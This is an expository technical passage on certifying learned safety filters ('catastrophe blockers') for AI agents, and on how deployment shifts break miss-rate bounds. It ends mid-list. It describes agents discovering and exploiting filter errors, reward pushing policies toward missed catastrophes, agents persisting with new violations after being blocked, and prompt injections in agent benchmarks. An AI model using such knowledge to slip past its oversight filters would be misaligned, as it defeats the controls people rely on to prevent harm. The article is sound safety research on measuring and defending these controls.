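# Distribution shift between a catastrophe blocker's certification data and its long-run deployment

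## What a catastrophe blocker is and what its certificate promises

A catastrophe blocker is a learned filter between an AI agent and the systems it acts on, such as a file system or a bank account. The agent proposes an action, and the blocker scores it for danger and stops it if the score reaches a set threshold. Developers use such a filter when one bad action can do more harm than a great many good ones can make up for. Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights how often it will fail, so confidence in a blocker has to come from measurement. People collect labelled examples of catastrophic proposals (the certification set), count how many the blocker lets through, and use statistics to calculate an upper bound on its failure rate from that count. The blocker's certificate consists of this bound and the assumptions behind it.

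The most important assumption is that later cases will resemble the examples. They may well differ in long-run use, because environments drift, users bring new tasks and further training changes the agent. Statisticians call any such change in the probabilities of situations, actions or labels a distribution shift. How much of a certificate still holds after a shift depends on what it promised and which step of its derivation used this assumption.

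### The filter between agent and world

Blockers come from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) starts from the problem that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action, or a similar one, and being penalized. Increasing the penalty therefore does not prevent the first occurrence.

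Saunders and colleagues put a human between the agent and its environment to watch every proposed action. If an action would be catastrophic, the human replaces it with a safe one and gives the agent a penalty in place of its reward. A dataset records each situation, the proposed action, and whether the human stepped in. No person can keep this up for the 100 million steps an agent may train for, so they train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, it permanently replaces the human. It prevented every catastrophe in two of the three Atari games they tried.

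They deliberately left "catastrophic" without a formal definition. An action is catastrophic if the human overseer would forbid it under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is still learning may drive too slowly, for example, but it must not hit anyone. Any certificate therefore depends on the overseer's judgment. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built warning systems for quadcopters from a person's decisions to stop a flight, and they note that the region the system treats as unsafe reflects how cautious that person was. A miss is a proposed action that the overseer would have forbidden but the blocker allows, so harm that the overseer would not have recognised is not counted.

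### Misses against false blocks

A blocker can also make the opposite error, a false block, by stopping an acceptable action. Lowering the threshold lets fewer catastrophic proposals through but blocks more harmless ones. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task, which implies that a very cautious setting may prevent the agent from learning the task at all.

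The trade-off between misses and false blocks gets worse as the scores of dangerous and safe situations overlap more. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which studies warning systems for drivers and robots, describes the extremes. No threshold can separate dangerous from safe situations if their score distributions are identical, and some threshold separates them without error if the distributions do not overlap. Real scorers fall somewhere in between, and collecting more examples does not shrink the overlap. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a paper on filters for language-model agents that use tools, makes this limit exact using the Neyman–Pearson lemma. As long as the agent's proposals do not react to the blocking, the lemma gives the lowest false-block rate attainable at each miss rate, and no wrapper or ensemble using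 the same information can go below it.

That curve depends on both the scorer and the population of cases. Ray tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a content-safety classifier already in production use, on two populations. On 60 curated tool calls, it missed 15% of the violations, with 9% false blocks. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark that includes malicious instructions planted for the agent to find, it missed 46%, with 10% false blocks. A miss rate is therefore close to meaningless without the population it was measured on. The same is true without the false-block rate, because a blocker that stops everything has a miss rate of zero.

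### One certification set, two bounds

Take a blocker with the following figures, which are illustrative and describe no real system. Its developers gathered 3,000 catastrophic proposals and put the threshold at the lowest score that any of them received, so the blocker stops all 3,000. In deployment the agent takes a million actions a month, of which 100 are catastrophic proposals. (Even a 1% false-block rate would then stop about 10,000 acceptable actions a month for the sake of those 100.)

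The true miss rate can still be above zero after no misses in 3,000. Two standard arguments give upper bounds on it, and one bound is three times the other.

One way to bound the chance of a miss is to rank the scores, an argument that comes from conformal prediction (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Suppose the deployed agent makes one more catastrophic proposal, and add its score to the 3,000 from certification. The blocker's threshold is the lowest certification score, so it misses the new proposal only if that proposal scores lowest of all 3,001. If the new score is as likely as any other to be the lowest, the chance of a miss is 1/3,001, or 0.033%. For a certification set of n examples, the chance is at most 1/(n+1). Ties can only lower it, because the blocker also blocks a proposal whose score equals the threshold.

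The other argument yields a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. Write e for a candidate miss rate, and let t be the score below which a fraction e of all catastrophic proposals fall. The blocker's true miss rate can exceed e only if its threshold is above t. Since the threshold is the lowest of the 3,000 scores, all 3,000 must then be above t. One proposal scores above t with probability 1 − e, and 3,000 independent proposals all do so with probability (1 − e)^3000. Setting (1 − e)^3000 = 0.05 gives e = 0.0998%, so with 95% confidence the miss rate is below 0.1%. A shortcut called the "rule of three" approximates the 95% ceiling as 3/n after n trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

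The two numbers for the same blocker differ because they average over different things. If many developers each repeated the certification with 3,000 fresh examples, some would happen to draw a very low-scoring catastrophic proposal, set a low threshold, and end up with a tiny miss rate. Others would draw none that low and set the threshold too high. If the scores are independent and continuous, the true miss rates of these blockers follow a Beta distribution. Feldman and colleagues note this for split conformal prediction, the variant used here, in which developers train the scorer and then set its threshold on held-out examples. In the example, the mean of that distribution is 0.033%, which is the conformal bound. Half of the developers have a miss rate below 0.023%, about 37% have one above 0.033%, and one in twenty has one above 0.1%, the PAC bound.

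The conformal figure is a probability over both the draw of the certification set and the draw of the next proposal, which textbooks call a marginal guarantee. The PAC figure holds the certification set fixed and limits how often such a set will give a false bound. This difference affects where a developer can set the threshold. A developer who accepts an average miss rate of 0.1% can raise the threshold to the third-lowest score, since 3/3,001 is just under 0.1%, which reduces false blocks. But the 95% upper bound on that blocker's miss rate is 0.21%.

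The choice of guarantee depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues contrast a single driver, who will probably face at most one collision and can accept a guarantee that holds on average, with a company that runs a fleet and has to worry about failures that happen together. A blocker's operator resembles the company much more closely. It draws one certification set and relies on it for every proposal the agent makes, so the effects of an unlucky draw don't average out over time. This favors quoting the PAC bound, provided its stronger assumption holds.

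### The lines that need the assumption

The conformal bound assumes exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues define a sequence as exchangeable when every reordering of it is equally probable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, but they are not independent, because an ace on the first deal makes an ace on the second less likely. Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws, such as repeated rolls of one die, all come from the same distribution, and no draw carries information about the next. This condition is stricter than exchangeability, since i.i.d. draws are always exchangeable but the dealt cards are not i.i.d.

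The ranking argument uses the assumption in only one step, the claim that the newcomer "is as likely as any of the others" to hold the lowest place. The proof by Luo and colleagues relies on the same step. It pools the old unsafe cases with the new one and ignores their order, so the new case is equally likely to hold each rank. The rest of the proof is counting. The bound holds even if the scorer is poor and the sample is small, though the blocker may then block many safe proposals. But if later catastrophic proposals tend to score lower than those used for certification, the claim is false and the 1/3,001 bound is no longer guaranteed.

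The PAC derivation needs more than exchangeability. It assumes that certification examples and later proposals are identically distributed, so that one value of e applies to all of them, and that the examples are independent, which permits raising 1 − e to the power of 3,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability is not enough because a high-confidence bound needs the quantiles of the certification scores to converge to the true ones, and with merely exchangeable scores they may not converge at all. Exchangeability alone still gives a weaker bound. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds twenty times its average at most one time in twenty, so the average of 0.033% gives a 95% ceiling of 0.67%, nearly seven times looser than the ceiling under independence.

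Independence is also easy to lose without noticing. Suppose the 3,000 proposals are 100 incidents with thirty rewordings of each, and the rewordings of an incident score almost alike. The multiplication then has about 100 independent factors instead of 3,000, and the rule of three gives 3% rather than the 0.1% the developers wrote.

Dependence among the deployed cases causes a different problem, which is that misses can cluster even when the average bound holds. In Luo and colleagues' driving example, the calibration snippets come from separate scenes, while a car on the road produces many snippets from one scene. Each of these snippets on its own is exchangeable with the calibration data, so the average bound holds for each, but their failures can be correlated. For the blocker, suppose all 100 catastrophic proposals in a given month are near-copies of one another. The expected number of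 misses is still at most one in thirty months, but there would be thousands of months with none and then a month with a hundred. Luo and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated on two real driving datasets. That is reassuring about driving, but less reassuring about an agent that has found one way past a filter and has a reason to repeat it.

The guarantee concerns catastrophic proposals only. Ray requires the violating examples used for calibration to be exchangeable with the violating proposals met in deployment; the proof does not use exchangeability of the whole stream, safe proposals included. The algorithm of Luo and colleagues also discards every safe example before ranking the rest. In the running example, 999,900 of the month's million actions are acceptable, and they could change completely without affecting the bound on misses, though the false-block rate might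 change. The number of catastrophic proposals could rise from 100 to 1,000 and the bound on the miss rate would still hold, but the blocker would have ten times as many chances to miss. The 100 catastrophic proposals that the certificate covers are only 0.01% of the traffic, so they could all change in character while every summary of the agent's overall behaviour stayed flat.

### How many examples a target needs

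The ranking argument needs few examples. Luo and colleagues show that a warning system can meet a target miss rate of ε with roughly 1/ε unsafe examples, and that about 1.5/ε, or 30 for a 5% target, is enough in practice to keep false alarms low. They tested a driver-alert system on recorded driving from the nuScenes and Lyft collections, using an off-the-shelf model that forecasts where other road users will go. Most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. At a 5% target on nuScenes, the miss rate stayed under its ceiling and the false-alarm rate was very low. The argument needs so few examples partly because its guarantee holds only on average, which is weaker than a PAC bound. With 30 unsafe cases and no misses, the PAC bound gives a ceiling of 9.5% at 95% confidence, about twice the 5% that holds on average.

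Luo and colleagues say a high-confidence guarantee needs far more examples, roughly 1/ε². That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose limit on how far an observed rate can stray from the true one. For a ceiling of 0.1% at 95% confidence, it requires about 1.5 million catastrophic examples. The zero-miss calculation above requires only 3,000 because it uses the fact that nothing got through. For a blocker with its threshold at the lowest certified score, the numbers of examples needed for the two kinds of guarantee therefore differ by a factor of about three, rather than hundreds.

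When the target miss rate ε is below 1/(n+1), where n is the number of unsafe examples, a rule that uses only the order of the scores and assumes nothing about their distribution can meet the target only by blocking some inputs regardless of their scores. Luo and colleagues prove that such a rule's false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (n+1)ε. With 3,000 unsafe examples and a target of 0.01%, that is 70%. The blocker could meet this target by applying its ordinary threshold to a random 30% of inputs and blocking the rest.

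Ray reached the floor in a test with real models. Twenty-three judges, most of them general language models prompted to rate an action's risk from 0 to 100, scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them malicious. For each of 500 splits, Ray set each judge's threshold on one half of the instructions and measured its errors on the other. Each half had only 17 or 18 malicious instructions, and a 5% target needs at least 19, because 1/(19+1) is 5%. All 23 judges therefore had to block everything at that target.

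Loosening the target to 10% made a threshold possible, but with Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, that threshold blocked 78% of the acceptable items while missing 1% of the violations. At a 20% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 13.8% of the violations, but the upper limit on that estimate was 26.4%, so Ray does not count the target as met. On the 60 curated tool calls, where the judges told violations apart more easily, a 7-billion-parameter model met the 10% target while blocking 3% of the acceptable calls, and a 3-billion-parameter model had to block 58%. The sample size therefore determines whether a target is attainable, and the scorer determines how many acceptable items are blocked to meet it. Ray notes that these splits measure how the procedure behaves on a finite dataset and do not show that deployed proposals would be exchangeable with the benchmark's.

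Ray treats the block-everything result as a reason to collect more violations. The arithmetic is right, but catastrophic proposals are scarce by nature. The agent in the running example makes 100 a month, so a certification set of 3,000 would take two and a half years to collect. Developers who do not want to wait will have to write examples, simulate them or borrow them from other agents. Each of these options makes it somewhat harder to assume that the examples and the later cases could have come in any order.

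Even a small miss rate adds up. For independent proposals, Ray gives the chance of at least one miss as 1 − (1 − β)^H, where β is the miss rate and H is the number of catastrophic proposals. At a miss rate of 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% in a month and 70% in a year. To hold the yearly chance to 5%, split evenly over the year's 1,200 catastrophic proposals, the developers would need an average miss rate of about 0.004%. By the floor, that requires about 24,000 catastrophic examples, as many as the agent would propose in twenty years.

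## How deployment leaves the certified conditions

Certifying a blocker takes years of examples, and the certificate must then hold for years of use. In that time the agent, its users and its surroundings will all change. Some but not all of these changes void the bound on misses, and they may do so without any effect the operator would notice.

Each entry in the certification set records a situation s, a proposed action a and the overseer's label y. Their joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of all their combinations, is a product of three factors:

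P(s, a, y) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(y | s, a)

P(s) is how often each situation comes up, P(a | s) is the agent's policy, and P(y | s, a) is the overseer's judgment of an action in its situation. A change in the situations or actions is a covariate shift if the overseer's judgment stays the same, and a change in the judgment is a concept shift. Deployment can alter these three factors in at least five ways.

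| What changes | What it alters |
|---|---|
| The environment drifts | P(s): familiar situations become more or less common |
| Users bring new tasks | P(s): situations appear that had almost no probability before |
| The meaning of "catastrophic" changes | P(y \| s, a) |
| Training updates the agent | P(a \| s), and through it the situations the agent reaches |
| Blocking changes what the agent proposes next | P(a \| s) and P(s), in a way that depends on the blocker |

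These changes don't necessarily break the certificate, because the bound still holds if only the frequency of catastrophic proposals changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists this pattern, called prior probability shift, among the main types of distribution shift. When Saunders and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic at first, and about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames. A 600-fold drop like this doesn't invalidate a certificate if the remaining attempts resemble the earlier ones.

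### New surroundings and new tasks

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight algorithms that enforce safety limits during training to produce policies that recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on others to measure the effect of a changed environment. For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the safe range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. For one standard algorithm, it fell from 87% to 77%. For the eighth algorithm, the share was only 37% even on the training patient, which left less room for a decline.

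Training on one patient is an extreme case, and some of the drop may come from the longer tests, which ran for seven simulated days compared with one day in training. The study tested policies rather than blockers, but it shows a complication that applies to blockers too. The traits that differ between patients, such as insulin sensitivity, are hidden from the agent. A blocker that received only glucose readings could get the same readings and proposed dose for two patients, even though the dose was safe for one and dangerous for the other. The environment would have changed, but in the blocker's data the change would look like a change in the labels. Which factor a change belongs to therefore depends partly on what the blocker can observe.

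New tasks disrupt a threshold more than gradual drift does, because the certification set may contain nothing like them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that flags an agent's replies by text similarity. With its threshold set on legitimate tasks, the guardrail raised no alerts on 192 replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. The zero-alert calculation used for the blocker would turn that result into a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% on each model's alert rate, assuming independent replies and unchanged tasks. On legitimate tasks with new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%).

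The templates and formats changed together, so it is unclear which caused the errors. The errors were false alarms, which an operator would soon hear about from annoyed users. Misses caused by a similar change could go unnoticed for much longer. Even before these changes, the calibrated threshold was a poor tradeoff because it cut the guardrail's detections among Luna's replies from 11 of 19 relevant cases to 1.

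Longer tasks can also be new in this sense. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work autonomously for long periods. The company paused access after observing unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It says that evaluations designed for models working over shorter periods may miss such behaviour, and that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. This is the developer's own account, and it gives no failure rates. The model and the length of its tasks changed together, and the evaluations were not blocker certificates.

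A small amount of new material can push the miss rate far above a tight certified bound. In the running example, the developers certified a miss rate below 0.1%. Suppose users bring a new kind of task, a tenth of the agent's catastrophic proposals now come from it, and the blocker misses 20% of those. Even if the miss rate on the other nine tenths is still only 0.1%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times the certified bound. The catastrophic proposals from the new task make up only ten in a million of the agent's actions, but they raise the chance of at least one miss in a month of 100 catastrophic proposals from 9.5% to 88%.

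Even if only one catastrophic proposal in 200 were of the new kind, rather than one in ten, the miss rate would be twice the bound. At this agent's pace, one in 200 is one proposal every two months. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, warn that a filter that is safe on average may be unsafe for a particular tool, so they certify each tool or category separately. This exposes a weak category if the certification data include it. A category that appears later has no certificate of its own, and the old average doesn't apply to it.

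### The same proposal with a new label or a new score

The overseer's standard can also change while the proposals stay the same. A company might stop trusting a supplier and forbid its agent to send customer records there. If the agent makes the same request as last week, the blocker gives it the same score, even though the request is now catastrophic. Suppose five such actions a month are added to the 100 in the running example, and the blocker allows all five. If it misses the original 100 at the maximum certified rate, its overall miss rate is about 4.9%.

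Statistics based on the proposals or their scores would not show the shift, because neither has changed. Somebody has to label cases again to detect it. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new data, describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way. New labels also help only if the labeller applies the right standard. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that test and adopt their own updates, states that fresh audit data cannot repair an evaluator's invalid reference standard.

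Deployment can also differ in a way the three factors don't cover, because the score can change while the situation, the action and the label stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found this in language models answering multiple-choice questions. They used conformal prediction to give each question a set of candidate answers that should include the correct one 90% of the time, and they set the threshold while the models answered alone. When the models then saw the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, the set included the correct answer only 74% of the time. The figure was about 94% when the other models disagreed among themselves or were all correct.

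Hu and Su call this a "score-mechanism shift". The share of sets that included the correct answer stayed at 76% overall, but it fell from 87% to 47% on questions where the models had been only just confident enough for the set to include that answer.

Their name for the shift depends on counting only the question as the input. If the conversation is also part of the input, the input has changed and this is a covariate shift. The experiment also used exam questions and unanimous, invented peers, so its numbers are weak evidence of how much worse a blocker would do. It is still relevant to blockers that are themselves language models and read the context around an action, like many of the judges Ray tested. Priye and colleagues list the score function among the things that developers must fix before they draw a certification sample. Freezing the model's weights fixes the function, but an action's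 score can still change if the surrounding text affects it. A developer who certified a blocker on isolated actions therefore has no bound for the same actions when they occur mid-conversation.

### Four and a half hours of oversight

The changes described so far can occur even if the agent stays the same, but the agent can also change by learning, as it did in the founding experiments on blockers. In the Atari tests by Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer watched a new agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over the oversight for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

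Nothing in an Atari game is truly a catastrophe, so "Trial without Error" treats certain outcomes as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

The classifier for Pong needed only 120 labelled catastrophes. If the developers had held out all 120 for certification and the classifier had missed none, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would still have been about 2.5%. In practice the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, both for the agent it had learned from and for other agents. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different network designs and settings, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had been rewarded in earlier training for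 entering the forbidden zone.

This is the best evidence that a blocker can keep working after a large change of policy. But the catastrophe was very simple. The paddle's position alone determined the label, so a small network could label almost every situation correctly, including those its own agent rarely reached. The agent that preferred the forbidden zone had practised entering it but had not trained against this Blocker.

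In Road Runner, catastrophes were more varied and the agent had a reason to cause them. Dying at the right moment sent it back to repeat part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second. With the first full version of the Blocker, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still preventing the usual form of this trick, but the agent had found another form in a part of the screen that looked unlike the rest. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different errors in an even earlier version of the Blocker.

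Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. With no oversight, the average death rate was 0.005 per frame. Retraining lowered the Blocker's rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, which is still one death per 10,000 frames.

The size of this improvement makes the case harder to interpret. Wrong labels would have weakened the Blocker against any agent, and a test on held-back examples with the same kind of mistakes would not have revealed them, so distribution shift does not fully explain the failure. It does explain the timing, because the same flawed classifier had kept deaths low for millions of frames before the agent's behaviour changed. A certificate issued during that early period would have looked sound.

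An agent's policy also keeps changing after it has mastered its task. In Pong, the trained agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. The agent attempted catastrophic actions less often when they switched learning off, and stopped when they also made it always choose its most probable action. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* states that the statistical results of its own tests of updated agents apply to the distribution the developers declared, and do not automatically carry over to shifted tasks. Much the same is true of a blocker's certification when an operator keeps training the agent behind it, even if every update looks minor.

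### Why reward leads the agent to the blocker's errors

Saunders and colleagues describe the Road Runner agent as performing a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent tries many actions and needs no knowledge of the blocker. Training can reinforce only the catastrophes that the blocker misses, because the agent receives a penalty when the blocker stops one. After a miss, the agent receives whatever reward the catastrophe brings, and training makes the action that caused it more likely.

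The running example shows how strong this selection can be. When a tenth of catastrophic proposals are of the new kind, that tenth accounts for 2.0 of the 2.09 percentage points of misses. If training rewards missed catastrophes, about 96% of the rewarded misses involve the new kind, so training will favour it. If the new kind grew to half of all catastrophic proposals, the miss rate would be about 10%, even with the blocker and its threshold unchanged. An average over accidental shifts in the environment is a poor guide to this effect, because an accidental shift might make catastrophic proposals easier to catch, while a shift driven by reward for misses tends to make them harder to catch.

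This only works if the agent gets reward from a catastrophe. In Pong it did not, and nothing in ordinary training favoured a missed catastrophe over safe play. The outcome also depends on how the agent learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what policy each learning objective leads to in the long run when the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, as can happen with a blocker.

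An algorithm that selects policies only by total reward, such as one that tries many and keeps the best scorers, settles on the policy that gets the most reward with the filter in place. It has an incentive to choose actions that do not trigger the filter, and to steer towards situations where the filter constrains it less. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, under suitable conditions, has neither incentive. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation as if the agent's later choices will be carried out rather than replaced by the filter, so it converges to the policy that would be best without the filter.

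In principle, then, a developer can choose an algorithm that does not learn to get past the blocker. That protection has two limits.

The proof assumes that the reward stays unchanged, but a penalty for blocked actions, like the one Saunders and colleagues used, makes the reward depend on the blocker's decisions. A Q-learning agent that happens to cause a high-reward catastrophe that the blocker misses will also learn to repeat it, because the action went through and earned a reward. An agent that ignores the blocker has no incentive to evade it, but still has an incentive to cause the catastrophe.

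### How a block changes the next proposal

An agent can respond to a blocker without any further training. If a language-model agent sees that its action failed, it may try another that it would not have proposed without the block. Ray measured the combined effect by running a 7-billion-parameter agent through AgentDojo's tasks again with a working filter in the loop, for 949 episodes in each condition.

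Without a filter, attacks planted in the agent's material succeeded in 45 episodes, or 4.7%. A strict filter based on a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced this to 4 episodes, or 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter filter using a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction too small to be statistically significant.

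Ray also compared runs of the same 389 tasks with and without each filter. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict filter, and five succeeded only with it. For the lighter filter, the counts were 29 and 22, so the attacks that appeared with it offset most of those that disappeared. A test on recorded actions cannot find such new attacks, because applying a filter to a fixed record can only remove actions.

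Ray treats the new attacks as direct proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. That is the natural reading, but some of the 22 could be ordinary variation, because an agent that chooses its words partly at random can fail on one run and succeed on the next with no filter at all. Repeated runs without a filter would show how many to expect from chance alone.

Ray also proves the difficulty with recorded data mathematically, so it does not depend on these counts. The proof uses two agents, one compliant and one persistent, that each make two proposals. The blocker gives every proposal the same score, so the scores cannot distinguish the agents. Each agent's first proposal is a violation 10% of the time. If the blocker allows it, both agents' second proposals are harmless, so records made without blocking are identical. After a block, the compliant agent's second proposal is still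 harmless, but the persistent agent's is a new violation 10% of the time.

To rule out every violation, the blocker has to stop each agent's first proposal and also the persistent agent's second. The expected number of harmless actions blocked is 0.9 for the compliant agent and 1.8 for the persistent one. No method that uses only the scores and the records made without blocking can determine which figure applies, however many records it has. A blocker that stopped only the first proposal would prevent every violation by the compliant agent, but would let a violation through one time in ten with the persistent one.

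The developers in the running example could have collected their 3,000 catastrophic proposals from an agent working without a blocker in a safe simulation. Their arithmetic would be correct, but the set would contain none of the proposals that the agent makes after a block. Recording the agent with the blocker on would include those proposals, but only for one threshold. A different threshold would block different actions and could lead to different proposals afterwards.

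## Adding a safety margin for a limited shift

An operator can rarely predict which of these changes will come or how they will combine. But if there is a limit on how far deployment can move from certification, the operator can add a safety margin by widening the certificate to cover the worst shift within that limit, without identifying the actual shift or modelling its cause. One margin can cover drift, new tasks, relabelled actions and a retrained agent. It is also in place before the first deployed action, whereas a method that learns from observed misses has to wait for a catastrophe.

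All of this depends on finding a limit that is true and also small enough to be useful.

### One number for any shift

The simplest margin uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Let d be this distance between the catastrophic proposals in certification and those in deployment. Once the developers have fixed the blocker and its threshold, "the blocker misses this proposal" is an event like any other, so its probability can differ between the two distributions by at most d:

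new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + d

This proof works for any blocker and any threshold. If the developers have 95% confidence that the old miss rate is below 0.1%, they have the same confidence that the new one is below 0.1% + d. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for graded losses, which would let a developer count some misses as worse than others. If every loss is between A and B, the expected loss changes by at most (B − A) × d.

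In the running example, the certified bound is 0.1% and the agent makes 100 catastrophic proposals a month. The margin has this effect:

| Distance d | Bound on the miss rate | Chance of at least one miss in a month, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10.1% | over 99.9% |

A useful margin therefore requires a distance of about 0.001. At a distance of 0.1, the margin is a hundred times larger than the bound it is meant to protect.

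The worst case that the formula assumes can occur. If a tenth of catastrophic proposals are of a new kind and the blocker misses all of them, the miss rate is about 10.1%. The earlier example of a new task had a miss rate only about a fifth as high, but reward for missed catastrophes pushes an agent towards the worst case.

A distance of 0.001 is also very hard to verify from data. Suppose the operator only wants to rule out that more than one in 1,000 catastrophic proposals are now of some named new kind. By the rule of three, this requires about 3,000 labelled catastrophic proposals from deployment with none of that kind among them, which would take two and a half years to collect. The developers could use the same 3,000 examples to certify the blocker afresh, and would then need no margin.

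The limit on the shift has to come from knowledge of how deployment can change, because counting cases is too slow. Monitoring the agent's overall traffic does not solve this problem. Catastrophic proposals are 0.01% of actions, so to guarantee a distance of 0.001 among them, the distance over all actions would have to stay below one in ten million.

### Less weight for older examples

A certification set may itself span years, and its oldest examples probably resemble next month's proposals less than its newest ones do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each example i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and set the threshold by a weighted ranking of the scores. They fix the weights in advance, without looking at the data. For a blocker, their result becomes:

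chance of a miss ≤ target + Σ w_i × d(Z, Z^i) / (1 + Σ w_i)

Z is the sequence of certification examples followed by the new case, Z^i is the same sequence with example i and the new case swapped, and d is again the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution of the sequence unchanged, so the margin is zero whatever the weights. If the cases are independent, each d(Z, Z^i) is at most twice the distance between the distributions that example i and the new case came from. An example from a very different period adds a large term to the sum, but giving that example a small weight shrinks the term.

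With equal weights, the method is ordinary conformal prediction, so the formula also shows how much an ordinary conformal bound can lose under a shift. The formula can improve on the simple argument when the examples are of different ages, but not when they all came from a single distribution. In that case, at a distance of 0.1, it gives a margin of up to 19 percentage points, while the simple argument gives 10.

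Barber and colleagues suggest weighting each example ρ times as much as the next newer one, with ρ slightly below 1. If the distribution moves by at most ε with each new case, the margin is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If it changed abruptly k cases ago and has been stable since, the margin is at most ρ^k.

They tested this on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, using prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 85.2% of the time. Setting ρ = 0.99 raised this to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the records, which removes any drift, ordinary intervals reached 89.9%, so drift very likely caused the shortfall.

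The method suits a 90% target better than the stricter target a blocker needs. With ρ = 0.99, the weights add up to only about 100 examples, too few to support a miss-rate target below about 1% unless the blocker stops everything. A 0.1% target needs ρ of about 0.999, which makes the drift margin roughly 2,000ε. To keep that margin to 0.1%, the distribution of catastrophic proposals could move by no more than 0.00005 a month. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive margin can be a substantial increase when the target error is extremely low. They also give a bound that multiplies the error rate instead of adding to it, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the data depart from exchangeability.

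They point out that a user probably needs only a qualitative idea of the shift, such as "gradual drift", to choose sensible weights. A certificate, however, must include a number. Farinhas and colleagues extend the weighted bound to other losses, including the false negative rate, which for a blocker is the miss rate. They note that the true distances are typically unknown and suggest bounding or estimating them where the setting allows.

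### Limits on how far a score can move

The best reply to this arithmetic is that total variation is the wrong measure of a shift, because it measures how much probability has moved but not how far. Suppose every catastrophic proposal used to score 90 out of 100 and now scores 89. The total variation distance between the two score distributions is 1, the largest possible, so the simple bound is useless. Yet lowering the threshold from 90 to 89 fully restores the certificate.

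Barber and colleagues already do part of this, because the margin in their main theorem depends only on the distance between the scores, not between the full data. A change that doesn't affect the scores therefore adds nothing to the margin. In their example with drifting inputs, the distance between the scores shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while the distance between the data does not.

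A limit on how far each score can move is more useful. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) gives the argument for teams of robots, and it also applies to a blocker. The argument pairs each deployed proposal with the one that would have occurred under certification conditions, given the same random events. If the change in conditions never lowers a catastrophic proposal's score by more than M, then every catastrophic proposal that would have scored at least τ still scores at least τ − M. The developers can therefore lower the threshold from τ to τ − M and keep the old bound on the miss rate, but the blocker will make more false blocks.

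Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use this argument to carry a guarantee from one policy to the next. Their main example is a simulated car passing a pedestrian who reacts to how the car drives, so a new driving policy changes the very behaviour that the old data described. The procedure has five steps:

1. The car drives many times under its current policy. For each run, the developers record the largest gap between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
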